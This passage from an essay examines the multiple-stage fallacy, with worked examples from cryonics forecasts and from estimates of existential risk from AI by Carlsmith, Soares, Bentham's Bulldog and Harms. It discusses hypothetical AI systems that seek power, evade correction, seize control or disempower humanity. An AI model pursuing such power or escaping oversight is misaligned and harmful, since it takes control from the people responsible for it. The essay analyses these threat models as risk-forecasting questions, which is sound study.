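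A list of stages is also a list of ways to fail. Describing failure in more detail raises its judged probability, which makes success look less likely. Yudkowsky was referring to this effect when he spoke of unpacking, and it seems natural to expect it in Kaufman's list of 31 ways cryonics could fail. The theory also predicts that if Kaufman had instead listed 31 developments that might help cryonics succeed, success would have looked more likely.

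Experiments with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a breakdown into branches, show errors in both directions. In one study in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978), experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. A second group did the same with three of the branches removed. The cases from those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but people were insensitive to what was missing. When Fischhoff and his colleagues presented one branch as two, people judged it more important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also describe the incomplete transfer of missing cases to "all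 other problems" and test several explanations for it.

A long list of possible causes can make failure look too likely, but it can also remind people of real dangers they might forget if given a shorter list. The fault-tree experiments do not establish that the longer list is the misleading one.

Kaufman's records contain one small example of how a longer list of stages affects an estimate. His spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, includes an estimate by a LessWrong user called jimrandomh, who named seven obstacles, entered zero for anything else, and arrived at a 29 percent chance of success. If he is the Jim who answered the 24 questions on the bus, as seems likely, his estimate fell to 20 percent with the longer list. That drop is noticeable but far from a collapse toward zero, though he may also have changed his mind for other reasons.

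The evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning about the inputs to a staged forecast more strongly than his advice to abandon forecasting by stages. Without stages, a forecaster has to estimate the overall probability directly, and people also do this poorly when many things must go right.

### Checks for someone using the method

A forecaster can guard against most of these errors with five checks.

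1. Write out the condition for every stage in full. "Will anyone pay to revive me?" is a different question from "Will anyone pay to revive me, if my company has survived for two centuries and scanning a brain has become possible?"

2. See whether the later probabilities rise. They usually should when early success is a sign of some lasting strength. If they stay flat, the forecaster should be able to say what makes the later stages harder.

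3. Merge stages that overlap and estimate the combined stage afresh. Kaufman could have asked himself directly how likely it was that something he had not thought of would ruin the plan. If his answer was well below 75 percent, the four "other" entries were too high.

4. Add the probabilities of other routes to the same outcome, counting any overlap only once. Whether a route is worth including depends on its size relative to the main route, which may itself be tiny.

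5. Estimate the total directly, preferably before multiplying, and compare. For cryonics there is a public figure to use. *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, an article on a blog about cryonics, reports that 436 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus collectively gave a person frozen today a 5.8 percent chance of revival.

The Metaculus figure is nearly ninety times Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. Some of the gap exists because the Metaculus forecasters assumed that the person had been frozen, whereas Kaufman also counted the ways of never reaching the freezer. The Metaculus figure can't be taken as correct either, since it had been as high as about 30 percent in 2021. But comparing the two figures can prompt a forecaster to recheck the individual stages. To reach Metaculus's 5.8 percent, Kaufman's 24 questions would need an average chance of success of 89 percent each, instead of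 74 percent. He could then ask which of his estimates he would be willing to raise.

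## The charge in estimates of AI risk

Joseph Carlsmith had read about the multiple-stage fallacy before he used stages to estimate the danger from AI. He was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global risks. The danger he had in mind was an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits this into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

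1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
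4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 percent by 2070.

Carlsmith cited both Yudkowsky's post and Kaufman's reply, and warned readers about much the same three errors that Yudkowsky had described. He accepted that one of them applied to his own estimate, since the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore called his figure a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

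He didn't claim much precision either. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent, without saying which premises' probabilities had changed.

As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. The check is weak, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also cautioned against shortening such arguments too far, because a very short list of premises can hide how many things have to happen.

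### Soares's critique

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought the figure was much too low. Soares is a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that anyone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every step will drift toward even odds, which pushes the answer toward 1.5 percent with six steps and 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's 5 percent is between the two, and Soares worried that most of it came from the method.

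Carlsmith's numbers give this suspicion some support. He gave the last premise 95 percent, but his estimates for the other five average 58 percent, which is not far from 50. But 40 percent for one premise and 80 percent for another don't look like the answers of someone merely avoiding extremes, and he gave reasons for each.

Soares tried the exercise himself. His estimates for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version they were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that even he had not fully allowed for the fallacy, but it may be mostly rounding, since he chose the numbers quickly and in steps of five. The eight-point drop is much smaller than the 72-point gap between his 77 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent.

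Most of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, as Soares acknowledged. Carlsmith gave a 35 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, while Soares gave 95 percent. Carlsmith then put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Soares put it at 95. Soares expected AI to pass quickly from doing little harm to being able to kill everyone, leaving little opportunity for people to learn from a trillion-dollar accident. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought a disaster that killed millions could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. A reader could accept all of Soares's argument about multiplying probabilities and still agree with Carlsmith on these questions.

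The criticism was probably right that one of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities, the 40 percent for his fifth premise, was too low. AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it are more likely to be able to take over completely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this and said he had been thinking about revising the premise. Raising its probability to 80 percent would double his total to about 10 percent without changing the other five.

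Critics have also exaggerated what the report says. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one critic described it as giving only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Another, who agreed that the report commits the fallacy, pointed out that the 80 percent was the probability that there would be strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems.

### Turning the argument around

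Carlsmith's original argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on several claims all being true. He also turned it into a disjunctive argument, whose conclusion follows if any one of several claims is true. In that version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if the systems are not feasible by 2070 (35 percent), or if they are feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them (20 percent), and so on through all six premises. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 95 percent.

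Soares objected that this only produces the mirror image of the same bias. If a forecaster gives even odds to each of n ways of surviving, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 1/2^n

which is 7/8 for three ways and 63/64, or 98 percent, for six. The forecaster sounds modest about every item and ends up almost certain that humanity will survive. Carlsmith replied that he had written the positive version for another purpose. Some people think it virtuous to be skeptical of any claim put to them, and he wanted to see whether stating the claims the other way round would change their answers.

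A disjunctive argument can exaggerate danger in the same way. Suppose a disaster can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 2 percent. The total is 20 percent, but someone who rounds each probability up to 5 percent gets 50 percent. People seldom do this sum explicitly, but they may make the same mistake when they conclude that disaster is likely because there are many ways for things to go wrong.

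Soares's remedy was to write a conjunctive argument for survival as well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to solve it. He imagined a cautious person giving these 50, 75 and 60 percent:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

So the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Soares said these were not his real estimates. The exercise is useful because a person who accepted both this argument and Carlsmith's would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and the chance of survival at 22.5 percent, leaving more than 70 percent unaccounted for. They would have to find out which stages were wrong.

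Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. A less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem, for instance. If humanity had a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, its total chance would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 0.38

or 38 percent. Soares's example therefore contains one of the errors that Yudkowsky warned about, a list of stages that the outcome may not need.

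Carlsmith's broader answer was that some arguments really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. Other arguments only look conjunctive because of how they are divided. A good division captures how the parts depend on each other, and when several premises share a cause, Carlsmith thought the cause should be a premise of its own. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate that directly and then add the chance that he would win even if he wasn't, as in the earlier example of the strong and weak candidates.

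For AI, Carlsmith suggested several possible common causes, including very rapid progress, general incompetence in governments and other institutions, and Yudkowsky being right about the whole subject. He saw little connection between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, except that early arrival and great difficulty could both be evidence that the pessimists understand AI better than he does.

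This is good advice, but Carlsmith's report doesn't follow it. None of its six premises is a common cause of this kind, so readers can't tell how much the later probabilities would rise if, say, institutions turned out to be incompetent. Carlsmith said he hoped to do more work on versions of the argument built around such factors.

### Five ways to avoid disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Reviewers broke this argument down in different ways. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) counted three open questions. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog counted five things that could prevent disaster and estimated the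 chance of each, assuming the others had failed.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly present training methods make AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods make it safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

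Disaster requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The 2.6 percent result covers only AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Bentham's Bulldog estimated about an 8 percent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

He anticipated the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered it in a footnote. He agreed that the error is real but said people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He said he had conditioned each estimate on the failure of the others. He also thought the Trump forecast was a poor comparison, because Trump would very probably have passed the remaining stages if he had passed the first three, whereas an AI that had escaped every earlier safeguard might still be unable to kill everyone.

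Listing the stages did help him correct one mistake. He first gave AI a 70 percent chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone, partly because he thought an advanced model could run only in a data center. When he learned that one might soon run on a personal computer, he raised the figure to 80 percent. This raised his total from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, and readers could see where the change came from.

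### What Harms found

Max Harms, who researches AI safety at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had made all three errors Yudkowsky described: failing to update enough on earlier stages, leaving out other routes to the outcome, and choosing middling probabilities. Harms identifies some definite faults in the calculation, but his other points depend on his belief that AI is very hard to make safe.

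The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at about 10 percent and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about a third. Bentham's Bulldog responded to these higher estimates by saying that taking "the outside view on each step", judging it from general experience and not from the details, still gives a total close to his own. In another footnote, he noted that 50 percent on each of the five steps gives 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent. Harms's best point is his objection that this is exactly the habit Yudkowsky warned about.

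The arithmetic supports Harms. Suppose one expert thinks each of the five safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing, which makes disaster 59 percent likely. Another thinks each has a 20 percent chance, which makes disaster 0.03 percent likely. A person who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should put the chance of disaster at about 30 percent, the average of the two totals. But if that person averages the experts' views one step at a time, each safeguard has a 55 percent chance of failing, which makes disaster only 5 percent likely. Averaging this way does not account for how each failed safeguard would be a reason to trust the first expert more.

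Harms also found that Bentham's Bulldog had counted some evidence twice. The third row of the table assumes that present training methods have failed, yet one of his reasons for optimism there is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for behaving as they want, which is itself a present method. A reader later told Harms that by "RLHF", the name of one technique that uses human ratings, Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant the whole range of current safety training. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of that technique might fail as a result. The complaint about double counting still holds, because if the second row covers more methods, even less in the third is new.

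Harms suggested merging the two rows into one with a 91 percent chance of success. Merging them doesn't change the total by itself, because the two 30 percent chances of failure already multiply to 9 percent. The total changes only if Bentham's Bulldog then revises the combined number. If he lowered it to 80 percent, his total would rise to 5.8 percent.

The first and fourth rows also overlap, but this matters much less. Bentham's Bulldog included a global ban among the reasons nobody might build superintelligence, and counted a shutdown after a near-miss separately. Even if he deleted the first row, his total would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9 percent.

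Harms was partly right about missing routes to catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog did account for misuse by humans, in a separate estimate. But the table has no clear place for a world in which most AI systems are safe and a single rogue one seizes power, or one in which people gradually lose control because they can't compete with AI. Someone who thinks these are likely would need to add them.

Harms's other objections are mainly about AI. He denied that existing systems are safe in any deep sense and thought they looked friendly only because they were too weak to do serious harm. He doubted that researchers could check safety plans written by an untrustworthy AI. He also expected a frightening accident to lead governments to take over AI development and race each other, whereas Bentham's Bulldog expected a ban. These objections may all be right, but they don't show a mistake in reasoning by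 stages.

These disagreements matter more to the total than the faults in the method do. Even if both the second and third safeguards were certain to fail, the remaining three numbers would give

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.29

or 29 percent. To get from there to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, a reader would also have to reject Bentham's Bulldog's views about near-misses, about AI's ability to defeat humanity, or both.

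Harms proposed replacing the table with two questions, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. This removes the overlaps but puts nearly the whole dispute into the second question, which makes it harder to see what people disagree about.

### Pessimists who multiply

In the same reply, Harms used a list of stages to make a hopeful outcome look unlikely. He wrote that a near-miss would save humanity only if the AI was scary, people noticed, they united against it, they won, and they then banned the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80 percent each have only about a one in three chance of all happening, and called the 60 percent estimate "insanely overconfident".

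Harms's five steps are open to the same criticism as the table. Governments that had noticed a dangerous AI, joined forces and beaten it would be unusually likely to ban such AI afterward. If the last two steps each had a 95 percent chance, the overall chance would be 46 percent instead of 33. This is still below the estimate of 60 percent, so Harms may have been right that the estimate was too high, but his list overstates the case.

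An invented dialogue on LessWrong applies the charge to pessimism more directly. The character Doomimir argues that AI which seems safe while it is weaker than humans may become deadly once nobody can correct it. He says that perhaps two dozen things will change between those two periods. Even if engineers foresee three quarters of them, not every solution will work the first time, and there will be problems nobody foresaw.

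The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If all 24 changes must go well and each has a 95 percent chance, the total is

0.95^24 = 0.29

or 29 percent. For the total to be 90 percent, each chance would have to average about 99.6 percent, a number that few people would dare to give. Simplicia compares Doomimir's argument to claiming that nobody could build an image generator because it would have to learn hands, birds, pleasing colors and much else. Image generators exist, because success at these tasks is not independent.

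One commenter illustrated the point with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Before anyone looks, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because every bean has the same color as the first. Doomimir's 24 problems could be linked in a similar way if one training method makes AI behave well in many new situations at once. If each problem needs its own solution, his pessimism is reasonable. Simplicia's arithmetic does not show which is true, and Doomimir responds to her question only by calling it stupid.

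Another commenter objected to the comparison with image generators because developers improved them through years of bad pictures that hurt nobody, whereas Doomimir is worried about a failure that leaves no second chance. That difference is a good reason to require a very high total probability of success before building such a system, but it isn't evidence about whether solving one of the 24 problems would make the others easier.
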